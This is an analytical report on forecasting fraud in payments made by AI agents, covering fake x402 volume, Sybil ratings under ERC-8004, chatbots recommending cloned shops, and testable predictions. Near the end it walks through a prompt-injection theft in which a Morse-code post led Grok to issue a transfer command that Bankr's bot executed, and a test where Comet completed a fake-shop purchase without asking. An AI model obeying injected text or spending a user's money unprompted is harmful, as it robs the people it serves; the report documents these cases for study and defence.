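Where an operator rewards volume, fake payments will make up much of that volume. LooksRare and Rarible support this prediction. OpenSea, which paid no such rewards, is a useful control, and the more believable estimate of its fake trading is about 2% by value. It would count against the prediction if a marketplace for agents paid volume rewards for several months and closed-loop tests flagged under 5% of its volume by value.

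Fraudsters will impersonate organizations that people and agents already trust. They copied bank websites in the 2000s, replaced the payment address on CoinDash's own site, and built fake NFT marketplaces. In 2025, Americans reported losing $2.9 billion to fake support staff and fake government officials, 14% of all losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). The prediction fails if most of the money that agents lose goes to unknown sellers trading under names they invented.

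Losses will concentrate where victims can't reverse the payment. In the FBI's figures, complaints involving cryptocurrency were 18% of the total by number but 54% by value. These figures overstate the contrast with cards, because a cardholder whose bank has refunded a stolen payment has little reason to complain to the FBI. In Europe, Central Banking's *Payment fraud rose to €4.2bn in 2024, say ECB and EBA* reports that bank transfers accounted for €2.5 billion of the €4.2 billion, up 24% in a year, and that customers bore a substantial share of the losses. But transfers also carry far more money than cards do. A fair test would compare the fraud rate by value on each payment rail, after removing fake trades. The prediction fails if the rates for stablecoins and bank transfers are no higher than the rate for cards.

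Bad offers will be numerous but will take a minority of the money. Satis Group called 78% of coin offerings scams, but after correction those offerings took about 6% of the money, and none of the 1,000 most popular NFT projects looked abandoned. This is the least secure of the predictions, because Hornuf and colleagues found that offerings affected by fraud raised about twice as much as the rest. It also applies only to offers, because fake NFT trades were very few but made up almost half the value. The prediction would be wrong if a handful of fraudulent sellers took most of what agents spend.

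Once a control works, fraud will move to the next weak point. Chip and PIN pushed British card fraud abroad, and PayPal's account checks left disputes with sellers as its main source of chargebacks. McKinsey's *Fraud management* (2018) describes the same movement as more shops worldwide adopted chip cards. Rising dollar losses would be weak evidence for this prediction, because losses grow in any growing market. The prediction would be wrong if fraud fell on the protected route and the fraud rate stayed flat on every other route for two years.

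Private controls on agent fraud will come before laws. PayPal built its defences eleven years before American regulators updated their guidance, and LooksRare cut its rewards before any rule on NFTs existed. ICOs are the exception, since the SEC and China acted in 2017 and no private control clearly worked. For agents, the prediction is nearly true already. ChatGPT Wallet has spending caps, and Gerut (2026), in *Consumers lost $12.5 billion to fraud last year*, reports that Amazon generally blocks independent shopping bots and sued Perplexity, an AI company, to keep its agents out. A stricter prediction to test is that the first large fall in a fraud rate for agent payments will follow a change made by a company, before any law written for agents takes effect.

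### What is different about agents

Agents act faster than people, which should shorten the wave. LooksRare filled with fake trades in its first month, when traders could earn daily rewards, and programs can pursue such rewards around the clock. Speed strengthens the prediction about irreversible payments, because a thief who controls an agent's wallet can empty it before the owner notices. It also strengthens the prediction that fraud will move, because fraudsters with fast software can try many routes quickly. But speed also helps defenders who can change the software or the rewards quickly.

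Identities are also easy to create. A person needs only a pair of cryptographic keys to open a blockchain address and, as Marino and Juels point out, can open as many as they like. One person can therefore play buyer, seller and satisfied reviewer, which strengthens the prediction about fake volume. When anyone can create new identities, people have less reason to trust an unknown name, so stealing a known one becomes more attractive.

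AI also makes it cheaper to run a bad offer. When each sceptic costs a scammer $1 and each naive buyer brings in $500, the model by Phua and colleagues implies that an offer without deliberate contradictions is profitable only if more than about 0.2% of its audience is naive. If an AI model answers sceptics' questions at a cost of one cent per sceptic, the threshold falls to about 0.002%. An offer that reaches 10,000 people, ten of them naive, would then make about $4,900 instead of losing $4,990. More bad offers therefore become profitable, and scammers can make them look respectable.

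The difference with no real precedent in the three markets is that millions of copies of one agent may share a weakness. Suppose criminals send a fake invoice to a million people and one in a thousand pays it. A thousand people lose money every time. Now suppose the invoice goes to a million copies of the same agent, and that such tricks work on this agent one time in a thousand. Nobody loses anything in 999 attempts out of 1,000, and in the other attempt everybody does. The average loss is identical, but a forecaster who watched the quiet attempts would record a fraud rate of zero. (Real copies have different instructions and spending limits, and the same model doesn't always give the same answer, so an attack would catch some share of them.)

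Shared weaknesses make it less likely that bad offers will take only a minority of the money, because one offer that fools a popular agent could take a lot of it. They strengthen the prediction about trusted names, since a convincing fake shop needs to fool only one model to reach all its users. They also help defenders, who can rely on a developer to update every copy within days. By contrast, counterfeit fraud on British cards began to fall only in 2009, years after shops had switched to chip and PIN.

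Many old fraud defences assumed that honest users were people, but some are now software. FICO's *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* gives speed as an example. Hundreds of payments in a few seconds used to be a sign of fraud because no person could make them, but an honest agent can. Checks on how a customer types or handles a phone also stop working when an agent acts for the customer. FICO sells fraud-detection software, but the point holds regardless of its commercial interest, and CAPTCHA has the same problem.

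This makes fake volume harder to measure. The common-funding test that analysts used on NFT trades would flag a company that fills fifty agents' wallets from one account and lets those agents buy services from each other, even if the company had done nothing dishonest. The prediction still holds, but a fair check of it should rely mainly on whether money returns to where it started.

Card protections lower the fraud forecast for most larger agent purchases, and the card networks have spent decades improving their filters. The Nilson Report's *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026) puts worldwide card fraud at 6.43 cents per $100 in 2024, down from 6.58 cents the year before. The American share of the losses implies a rate of about 10 cents per $100 in the United States. The Nilson Report, a trade publication, counts the losses of card issuers, merchants and processors, so it misses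 cardholders who paid a fake shop and got no refund. Even so, these rates are far below any in the token markets. They strengthen the prediction that irreversible payments will have higher fraud rates than cards, but weaken any forecast of enormous total losses while cards carry most of the money.

### A market of $100 million a year

If agents spent $100 million in a year, they would place about 460,000 orders at the $218 average that Forter reported for agent orders. The next table applies the past rates to this market.

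| Rate taken from | Rate by value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payment cards worldwide, 2024 | 0.064% | $64,300 |
| PayPal, late 2001 | 0.42% | $420,000 |
| PayPal at its peak, 2000 | 1.21% | $1.2 million |
| Online shops, 2000 | 3.6% | $3.6 million |
| ICO scams, corrected, without Pincoin | 0.3% | $300,000 |
| ICO scams, corrected, with Pincoin | 6% | $6 million |
| ICO scams, as Phua and colleagues assume | 40% | $40 million |
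| NFT thefts through phishing | 0.4% | $400,000 |
| NFT fake trades | 45% | $45 million of fake volume |

The estimates range from $64,300 to $40 million, a more than 600-fold difference, excluding the fake trades, which are not losses in themselves. The ICO estimates alone vary more than a hundredfold, and including or excluding one offering, Pincoin, accounts for a factor of twenty. Any single figure for agent fraud drawn from these cases depends on a choice like this, even if the choice is not stated.

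The fake-trade row shrinks the market instead, leaving only $55 million of real spending.

Splitting the market by payment rail narrows the range. Suppose cards carry $90 million and stablecoins carry $10 million, which is a little more than x402 would move in a year at its August 2026 pace. Agents are as new to the card system now as PayPal's users were in 2000, so applying PayPal's rates of 0.42% to 1.21% to the cards gives about $380,000 to $1.09 million. For stablecoins, a range from the NFT theft rate of 0.4% to the corrected ICO rate of 6% gives $40,000 to $600,000. The total is about $0.4 million to $1.7 million.

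If the split were reversed, with $90 million in stablecoins, the total would be about $0.4 million to $5.5 million. The low end would barely change, but the high end would more than triple. The forecast therefore depends on how quickly agents move away from cards, and a forecaster who can't predict that should give a separate figure for each payment rail.

Both ranges have a weakness. The 6% comes from people buying speculative tokens, while an x402 payment usually buys a few cents' worth of data, and nobody knows whether buyers of data get cheated as often. The card rates could be too high. If agents' card payments turned out to be as safe as card payments in general, the low end of the first range would fall to about $100,000.

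### Earlier forecasts and how they did

Criminologists made a similar forecast in 2008 about phones that could also pay for things. Farrell and Whitehead (2008), in *Anticipating Mobile Phone ‘Smart Wallet’ Crime*, warned that these phones would be more attractive to steal and that new forms of theft and violence might follow. They wanted police to talk to manufacturers before the problem took hold. Birch (2008), in *moving target*, argued the opposite, because people notice a missing phone sooner than a missing wallet and a bank can switch off the payment function remotely. Birch quoted, without vouching for it, a figure of 25 minutes to notice a missing phone and a day to notice a missing wallet.

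Phone theft did rise, from 1.6 million smartphones stolen in the United States in 2012 to 3.1 million in 2013 (Farrell 2015). But Apple Pay, which brought phone wallets to a mass market, launched only in October 2014, so most of those thieves must have wanted the handset. Farrell and Whitehead got the direction right, but wallets can't be the main reason for the rise. Theft counts also don't show how often thieves spent money from stolen phones, which is what matters for payments. And because Farrell and Whitehead warned of what "could" happen, without a number or a date, hardly any outcome would have proved them wrong.

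Companies were testing phone wallets in Japan, but Farrell and Whitehead thought Japan a bad place to look for crime problems because it had so little crime. Similarly, OpenAI released its wallet first to American subscribers on an expensive plan, and a low fraud rate among them may be a poor guide to what happens once cheaper plans get it and criminals think it is worth targeting.

Forecasts of card fraud are easier to check. In 2018, McKinsey used Nilson data to predict that worldwide losses would grow from almost $23 billion in 2016 to $41 billion in 2024 and about $44 billion in 2025. The Nilson Report's count for 2024 was $33.4 billion, so the forecast for that year was about 23% too high. The Nilson Report now expects losses to reach $41 billion in 2030, six years later than McKinsey did. Card spending kept growing but the fraud rate fell, which a forecaster will miss by extrapolating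 from past growth in losses.

In 2016, the British market-research firm Juniper Research forecast that online payment fraud would reach $25.6 billion in 2020. The firm later estimated the 2020 total at $17.5 billion in *eCommerce Losses to Online Payment Fraud to Exceed $20 Billion Annually* (2021). The forecast was 46% too high if both figures cover the same payments, but Juniper may have counted different payments the second time. Outsiders can't easily check this because Juniper produced both figures.

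The most quoted forecast of AI fraud comes from Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm. It predicted that generative AI could help push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. Deloitte's staff gave each of the 26 kinds of fraud in the FBI's data a score for how much AI might help the criminals, then assumed growth rates for each kind under three scenarios. (Deloitte gives the overall growth as 32% a year. That would produce about $37 billion, and reaching $40 billion takes 34%.)

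Deloitte's forecast is roughly on course if it was for losses from all internet crime. Its figure for 2023, $12.3 billion, must include nearly all such losses, because the FBI counted $12.5 billion that year. Steady growth from there to Deloitte's forecast would bring losses to $21 billion or $22 billion in 2025, and the FBI's total for that year was $20.9 billion.

But many readers take the $40 billion to mean losses caused by AI, and Deloitte has encouraged this reading. The Korean version of its forecast, *생성형AI로 증폭되는 은행업계 딥페이크와 금융사기 위험*, describes even the $12.3 billion for 2023 as fraud based on generative AI. The FBI linked only $893 million of the 2025 losses to AI, so on this reading Deloitte's forecast for that year is about 24 times too high. The FBI's figure is surely too low, because many victims never learn that AI was involved. The Consumer Federation of America tried to correct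 for unreported crimes and estimated AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is still less than a third of Deloitte's forecast for 2025.

Deloitte's forecast was less accurate for individual types of fraud than for the total. Its leading example was business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment, and its aggressive scenario had AI-assisted email fraud reaching $11.5 billion by 2027. The FBI recorded about $2.7 billion of business email losses in 2022 and $3.0 billion in 2025, of which it linked $30 million to AI. Investment scams were the largest part of the 2025 total, at $8.6 billion. Total losses would have to grow 38% in each of the next two years to reach $40 billion, compared with 26% in 2025. Biometric Update's *Deloitte predicts losses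 of up to $40B from generative AI-powered fraud* gives the conservative scenario as about $22 billion, which losses will pass if they grow 6% from their 2025 level.

A later Deloitte forecast is easier to check. Deloitte expects American losses from authorised push payment fraud to rise from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028. It names its data source, the Federal Trade Commission's complaint records, and counts only 20 of the 48 kinds of fraud recorded there. The 2024 figure is an estimate based on Deloitte's assumptions, so a fair check in 2029 would have to apply the same assumptions to the new records.

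Other forecasts are too vague to check. Experian (2026), a credit-reporting company, predicted that fraud involving shopping agents would reach a "tipping point" in 2026 and set off major conversations about liability and regulation. Those conversations have happened, but they would have happened whether there was a great deal of fraud or very little. *We Warned You*, a post by the fraud-prevention company FraudNet, revisits a prediction that over a billion malicious AI agents would be at work in the financial system by the end of 2024. It concludes that whether the world has reached a billion "depends on how you count", and concedes that the timing was about two years too early, yet calls the direction "exact".

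Figures also change meaning as other companies repeat them. Financial IT's *Fraud to Cost Financial Institutions $58.3 Billion by 2030 Globally* (2025) reports a Juniper forecast that all fraud will cost financial institutions $58.3 billion by 2030, up from $23 billion in 2025. It gives fake identities that combine real and invented details as the main driver. FICO uses the same $58.3 billion for losses tied to generative AI.

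Most of these forecasters profit from worry about fraud. Experian, FICO and FraudNet sell products to prevent it. Deloitte advises banks, and its article urges them to hire, train and buy technology. Juniper Research sells its forecast in a $5,865 package, according to its *Fraud Detection & Prevention in Banking Market*, which also predicts that financial institutions will spend $39.1 billion on fraud prevention in 2030, up from $21.1 billion in 2025. The Nilson Report, which sells subscriptions but takes no advertising, is the one that expects the fraud rate to fall. These interests don't make the other forecasts wrong, and Deloitte's total has held up well so far, but they are a reason to ask for a forecast that an outsider can score.

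### A template for a forecast that can fail

A forecast for AI agents needs a measure, a data source that the forecaster doesn't control, a date, a probability, and a statement of what would change the forecaster's mind before that date. The table gives these for the six predictions. The probabilities are judgements based on the past markets and on how agents differ from people, and they don't yet include any evidence from agent markets. They are in steps of five or ten percentage points because three cases, two of which overlap, are too few to justify more precision.

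| Prediction | Measure | Data source | Date | Probability | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake volume | In at least one agent market that rewards volume, closed loops make up over 25% of value | Public blockchain records | End of 2027 | 90% | Operators stop paying for volume |
| Trusted names | At least half the money stolen through agents goes to someone posing as a known firm, person or agent | Published cases from police, banks and scam-checking services | End of 2027 | 60% | More thefts of wallet keys, which need no disguise |
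| Irreversible payments | Fraud rate by value, without fake trades, is at least three times as high on stablecoins as on cards | Blockchain analysis; card-industry figures | End of 2028 | 70% | Stablecoin issuers routinely return stolen money |
| Many bad offers | Over 10% of listed sellers are fraudulent, but they take under 10% of spending | Independent audits of agent marketplaces | End of 2027 | 60% | One fake seller fools a widely used agent |
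| Movement | Within two years of a control that halves fraud on one route, the rate on another rises by a quarter | Bank and card-industry figures | End of 2029 | 60% | Companies put the same control on every route at once |
| Private controls first | A published fraud rate for agent payments halves after a company's change and before any law written for agents takes effect | Company reports; official records of new laws | End of 2028 | 65% | A large country passes such a law in 2027 |

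Anyone can then score the forecaster with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better: a 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so a forecaster who doesn't average below that over many questions is no more useful than someone who always answers 50%.

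The forecaster should also decide in advance how to treat a question if nobody publishes the data needed to answer it. This is a real risk for the prediction about private controls, because a company with a high fraud rate has a strong reason to hide it. The safest rule is to record the question as unresolved and report the number of unresolved questions alongside the score. Otherwise a forecaster could look accurate by asking mostly about things that nobody measures.

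## Fake activity and fake reputations in agent markets

The prediction about fake volume is the easiest of the six to check now, because agents that pay in stablecoins leave a public record, most of which comes from the x402 protocol. Another public record, built on the ERC-8004 standard, contains agents' identities and the ratings they receive.

### How an x402 payment works

An agent that needs the text of a web page can buy it from Firecrawl for one cent per query. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* describes Firecrawl among other x402 sellers, and Coinbase's *How x402 works* sets out the steps of a payment. The agent requests the text, and Firecrawl's server replies with the code for "Payment Required", the price, the address to pay and the tokens it accepts. The agent then signs a message authorising a one-cent transfer and resends its request with that message attached.

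The server forwards the message to a facilitator, which checks whether the payment is valid. If it is, the server does the work, and the facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee (gas). The server then delivers the text. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that supports x402, notes that the facilitator never holds the money.

Two features of this design help anyone who wants to fake activity. The payer pays no gas, and the public record shows which address paid which, but not who controls the addresses or whether the seller delivered anything. (Security flaws in x402 are a separate problem, which *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) examines.)

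### Why acting like a bot proves nothing

In October 2026, *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) presented 138.5 million x402 transactions on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase launched, as a sign of rapid growth in payments by AI agents. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had already examined almost as many transactions and concluded that such a count is poor evidence of adoption.

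The study counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over the 280 days from September 17, 2025, to June 23, 2026. Transfers carry no x402 label, so the study counted those in USDC, the dollar stablecoin used for nearly all x402 payments, that had a signed authorisation and came through one of 30 known facilitators. Counting every USDC transfer sent by any address that had ever relayed a signed authorisation would have raised the total to $42.3 billion.

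To find fake trading, analysts of earlier markets looked for accounts that traded around the clock, in identical amounts, from wallets with a common funder, but honest agents do all of these things too. An agent that buys data at a tenth of a cent per query may make thousands of identical payments at any hour. Tests based on round numbers or first digits don't help either, because the seller sets a fixed price.

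Timing still gives a weak signal. Ling and colleagues scored how unevenly each payer's activity was spread over the day, with 0 meaning a constant rate. The median score was 0.79 for customers of services in Coinbase's public catalogue and 0.08 for wallets whose payments were provably fake. But an honest agent that runs on a fixed schedule would also score close to 0.

Tracing payments works better, since a real purchase moves money to somebody else. Ling and colleagues traced who funded each payer, whom it paid, and where the recipient sent the money next. It is normal for one account to fund fifty agents, but a seller that sends its takings back to the account that funded its customers is much harder to explain.

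### Where the money went

The researchers put each payment into one of three categories. The averages in the last column come from dividing value by number.

| Category | What the public record shows | Share by number | Share by value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or all the money stayed inside a closed group of wallets | 21.2% | 54.1% | $0.82 |
| Internal | Payer and recipient belong to one linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | 16.8% | $0.09 |
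| Unattributed | The money reached an address outside any group the researchers could link to the payer | 15.0% | 29.1% | $0.63 |

Nearly all the fictitious payments came from three wallets, which paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of each other. Large totals are cheap to fake this way, because a wallet can send itself the same dollar a million times.

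The largest internal group belongs to an operator that advertises as lnpay. A funder split $10,000 among 337 wallets in amounts of $40 or $50. These wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which received $415,765 and sent 98.3% of it back to the funder. Because a little money left the group, Ling and colleagues did not call the payments fictitious.

Internal payments may be innocent. A company that holds wallets for its customers might use such transfers for bookkeeping while doing real business off the blockchain. The researchers make no claim about intent and argue only that these payments aren't evidence of independent buyers, much as a card processor's internal ledger entries aren't sales. They linked wallets only when the wallets shared a funder that dealt almost exclusively with one operator, or when their addresses had the same improbable pattern. Even if the wallets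 in every group linked by funding alone had unrelated owners, fictitious and internal payments together would still be 72% of all payments by number, down from 85%.

Independent trade is therefore hard to measure. It was at most $20.3 million, the total that is not provably fictitious. The lower estimate is $187,861, which apparently unconnected payers sent to services listed in Coinbase's catalogue. The true figure could be well above that, since a real seller need not be in the catalogue. The catalogue's 25,163 listings on Base lead to only 811 addresses, of which 249 have ever earned $10 or more.

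Ling and colleagues also trained a model on 438 payers that seven people had labelled by hand. The model classified 88% of the unattributed payers as behaving like fakes. This adds little evidence that those payers are fake, because the labellers judged payers by their behaviour, and honest bots behave much like fake payers.

### Do other measurements agree?

Other analysts also find that a large part of x402's value is not real trade. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) started with $52.7 million of payments on three blockchains and removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This left $25.6 million, about half the value. A fleet like lnpay's could pass these filters because it has hundreds of apparent buyers.

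Hodge then estimated how much of the remainder came from AI agents rather than ordinary scripts. A loose test required small payments of varying size, and a strict one also required activity over several months and either an ERC-8004 registration or more than one seller. The strict test gave 0.6%, or roughly $150,000, and the loose test gave 7.5%, or roughly $1.9 million. Both tests classify an agent that keeps buying one product at one price as a script, so they probably miss some agents.

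Artemis, a data firm, filters out wallets that trade with themselves or pass money in circles. Levine, an investor in cryptocurrency companies, compares three figures for the same 30 days: $24 million reported in the press, about $3 million on the blockchain, and $1.6 million after the filter. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* reports that the filter marked an average of 64% of transactions as "gamed" between November 2025 and February 2026. Artemis keeps the filter's detailed rules secret so that fakers can't evade them, so outsiders can't check them either.

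The estimates agree more closely on the value of payments than on their number. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which uses Artemis data up to April 2026, counts $15.0 million of payments after filtering, within the range that Ling and colleagues allow. But it counts 109.6 million transactions, compared with Ling and colleagues' 20.5 million unattributed transactions. Visa covers more blockchains, but its filter must also accept many payments that Ling and colleagues call internal. Jin and colleagues counted $639,049 over 30 days, mostly in July 2026, without filtering, so their total is best read as an upper limit on real x402 trade on Base.

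### A quarter of a cent per fake

Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost about $355,600 in gas, or 0.26 cents each. They multiplied the number of payments by the price of ether and the average gas use in 39 receipts from a single day in June 2026. A second estimate, based on 612 receipts from every facilitator and month, came to about $143,000, or a tenth of a cent each. The second estimate is more believable because gas was cheaper in the months when most of the payments happened.

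On LooksRare, a trader who faked a sale had to earn back the marketplace's 2% fee. On x402, facilitators paid even the network fees, so someone with many wallets could fake activity for almost nothing, and even a small reward made it worthwhile. Public rankings such as x402scan order services by the number of completed payments, and promoters of some crypto tokens cite payment counts.

If free gas encouraged the fakery, charging for payments should reduce it. Coinbase, the largest facilitator, now charges a tenth of a cent per transaction after the first 1,000 each month. At that price, lnpay's payments would cost about $31,600, more than four times the $6,917 that left its loop. When Coinbase's fee took effect on January 1, 2026, payments fell by about 684,000 a day, the largest lasting drop in the data. Some fleets were shutting down in the same weeks, so the fee can't explain the whole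 drop.

The number of payers was an earlier warning sign. It fell from 175,234 in October 2025 to 46,791 in December, while average payments per payer rose from 23 to 920. A market that is winning customers would normally gain payers as well as payments.

### Identities and ratings under ERC-8004

ERC-8004, a standard that launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, provides public registers to help agents judge other agents they have never dealt with. An agent's owner registers it and receives an NFT that links to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it. Anyone with a wallet, except the owner and authorised operators, can then rate the agent. An agent that wants to hire a translation agent, for example, can read the file and average the ratings before deciding whether to pay. The standard also provides for independent checks of an agent's work, but nobody had used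 that part by May 2026.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil accounts | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
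| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Across the three blockchains, only about 7% of registered agents have a valid file that lists a service. The share with a working service may be lower, because a listed service may no longer run. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a data dashboard, reports that 270 of the 2,040 agent hosts it contacted responded.

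To find Sybil accounts, Xiong and colleagues grouped reviewers whose first funds came from the same wallet. Ling and colleagues consider this kind of evidence insufficient by itself, because a platform may fund wallets for many separate customers. The same test caused much of the disagreement about fake trades on OpenSea, so the flagged shares could be considerably too high.

Evidence that doesn't rely on funding also supports the general picture. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain had no proof of payment or of a completed task. On Base, 94% of reviewers had never sent the kind of USDC transfer that x402 uses, so they can't have bought anything through x402 during the study. In ASPERN's more recent count, ten addresses had written 38% of 817,827 ratings, although an honest monitoring service that rates thousands of agents would also produce this kind of concentration.

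Xiong and colleagues found that one fake perfect score, which costs about a quarter of a cent on Base, would lift the typical rated agent's average to 90 out of 100. For example, an agent with two ratings that average 85 would reach 90 with a third rating of 100. Destroying a reputation is just as cheap because the standard sets almost no limit on the size of a score. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

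The standard's designers warn against averaging all ratings and expect users to choose which reviewers to trust. Xiong and colleagues reply that the services meant to identify trustworthy reviewers don't exist yet. Using the median instead of the mean would keep a single extreme score from skewing the result, but it wouldn't stop someone with enough wallets to outnumber the honest reviewers.

Agents have little to gain from a false reputation so far. The median agent on Base had received only 70 cents through x402, though that is 259 times the cost of a false rating. Not all the flagged ratings look like self-promotion. Where an agent also had other ratings, the flagged ones raised its score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by a median of 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of the flagged reviewers may be programs that post ratings in bulk.

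### Scoring the fake-volume prediction

The forecast gave a 90% chance that, by the end of 2027, closed loops would make up over 25% of value in at least one agent market that rewards volume. They made up 54% of value on x402, compared with almost 45% for NFTs on Ethereum and at least 95% on LooksRare. By number, fakes made up 21% of transactions on x402 and 1.5% in the NFT market. This difference fits the incentives, since rankings of x402 services count payments, while LooksRare rewarded traders by value.

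The prediction may already have come true, depending on what counts as a reward. LooksRare paid users per dollar traded, but nobody paid x402 users that way, so under a strict definition the prediction can't be scored until an agent market's operator pays for volume. The 54% figure also depends heavily on wallets that paid themselves, which account for about $23.1 million of the $23.9 million in fictitious payments. Without those payments, closed loops make up under 4% of the remaining value.

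The 4% figure understates fakery, because an operator can avoid being counted by letting a few cents leave the loop. Adding the internal payments raises the share to 39%, which is probably too high. A better rule for scoring the prediction would treat a loop as closed if at least 95% of the money returns to its source, which would include lnpay. Even under the strict definition, the x402 evidence doesn't justify a forecast below 90%, since so much fakery appeared when the rewards were only indirect.

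### Who loses from fake payments

These results come from one protocol, which researchers can study because its payments are public. Card networks don't publish individual agent purchases, so outsiders can't run the same tests. Faking volume on card networks should be less attractive, because a fake $1 sale would cost about 33 cents in typical card fees.

The fake x402 payments have no obvious direct victim. The facilitators paid the gas, including, by the higher estimate, about $241,000 for payments by the operators that Ling and colleagues could name. Someone may have bought a token because its payment numbers looked impressive, or built a service for customers who didn't exist, but neither study identifies such a person. Xiong and colleagues also leave open whether false ratings have cost anyone money. Much of this activity is fake but not yet fraud in the sense of taking money by deceit.

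Fake activity makes real fraud harder to measure. Suppose thieves had stolen $10,000 from x402 users during the 280 days. The fraud rate by value would be 0.02% of all recorded payments, 0.05% of the largest amount that could be independent trade, or 5.3% of the amount shown to have reached a listed service. The first two rates are below the worldwide rate for payment cards, and the third is about 80 times the card rate. The prediction that stablecoins will have at least three times the fraud rate of cards can't be scored until somebody narrows that range.

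## Agents tricked into paying, and agents that cheat

Most of the fake payments on x402 took nothing from anyone. Fraud that takes a buyer's money with the help of an AI system is much less well documented. In the best-known case, people paid fake shops that a chatbot had recommended.

### Copycat shops in chatbot answers

By June 2026, ChatGPT was listing fake Russell & Bromley shops in its answers. The retailer Next had bought the chain, according to RUSI, but the original website was gone, so a customer who searched for it by name could find only copies.

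*‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, from the British consumer-protection body National Trading Standards, lists five cloned sites that took payment for goods that never arrived. Four of them used the Russell & Bromley name with small additions such as "London" or "officials". AI recommendations sent the sites hundreds of visitors a day, according to Ask Silver, the scam-checking service that found them. National Trading Standards officially confirmed the finding without measuring the traffic again, and did not report how many people paid or how much they lost.

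National Trading Standards also accuses criminals of "poisoning" AI models by planting documents in their training data. The research it cites suggests that a small number of documents can be enough, but this doesn't show that anyone did it here. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT searched the web and found the copies. If so, anyone who can clone a website could use the same method.

Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, describes a wider test that the company Podqi published in November 2026. Podqi asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity about 151 brands, with questions such as where to buy them and whether they had regional websites. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, reports that the test covered 6,795 answers. Risky sites included those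 that impersonated real or closed shops and those that sold knockoffs. Perplexity showed a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it.

If each chatbot gave a third of the answers, about 9% of all answers contained a risky site and about 5% recommended one. Ordinary shoppers would probably see fewer risky sites, because Podqi asked about regional websites and that question often produced bad answers, but customers of small brands would see more.

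### Two emptied wallets

The documented cases in which an AI agent sent the money itself come from cryptocurrency, where the transfers are public.

On May 4, 2026, an attacker took 3 billion DRB, a cryptocurrency token, from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* puts the tokens' value at $155,000 to $200,000. Grok had a wallet because Bankr, a service that moves tokens when people post instructions on X, opens one for every X account that interacts with it.

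The theft used prompt injection, which works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one run of text and can't always tell which parts to follow.

In CryptoSlate's reconstruction of the theft, the attacker first found that Grok's wallet held a membership NFT, which seems to have widened what the wallet could do on Bankr. The attacker then posted a message in Morse code and tagged Grok. Grok translated it in a public reply, which told Bankr's bot to send the tokens, and the bot treated the reply as a command from the wallet's owner. The original post has since disappeared, so part of this account relies on what other users wrote about it.

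Bankr's developer, who goes by 0xDeployer, confirmed that 80% of the money had come back and said the DRB community would discuss the rest. That leaves a loss of $31,000 to $40,000. An earlier version of Bankr's agent had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this, but the developers left the rule out when they rewrote the software. A single software update can remove a control on an agent, but it could not have removed the chips from British bank cards.

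The AI Incident Database, a public register, lists the theft. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks AI incidents, also lists it, in *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). Both rely on press reports, so neither independently confirms the theft. The OECD record, written by an AI system, gives two different ranges for the loss.

Another agent lost more money by mistake, not through theft. According to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, the programmer Nik Pash gave an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde $50,000 in cryptocurrency and an account on X on February 20, 2026, and told it to turn the money into $1 million. Two days later the agent tried to send $4 to a man on X who had asked for help and whose uncle, according to the agent, had tetanus. It instead sent him all its holdings of a joke token. The agent put the loss at a quarter of a million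 dollars, while the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) gives $441,000. Such figures are usually the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price, and the recipient of a large holding can rarely sell it all at that price.

Even if the man invented the uncle, his lie accounts for about four dollars of the sum and the agent's mistake for the rest. A forecaster who counted the whole sum as fraud would report more than twice the actual fraud losses from these two wallets.

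### Testing agents on fake shops and dishonest sellers

Controlled tests let researchers see how often an agent falls for a trick without waiting for victims. In August 2025, the browser-security company Guardio built a fake Walmart shop and asked Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved address and card details and completed the order without asking. In others, it stopped or left the checkout to the user.

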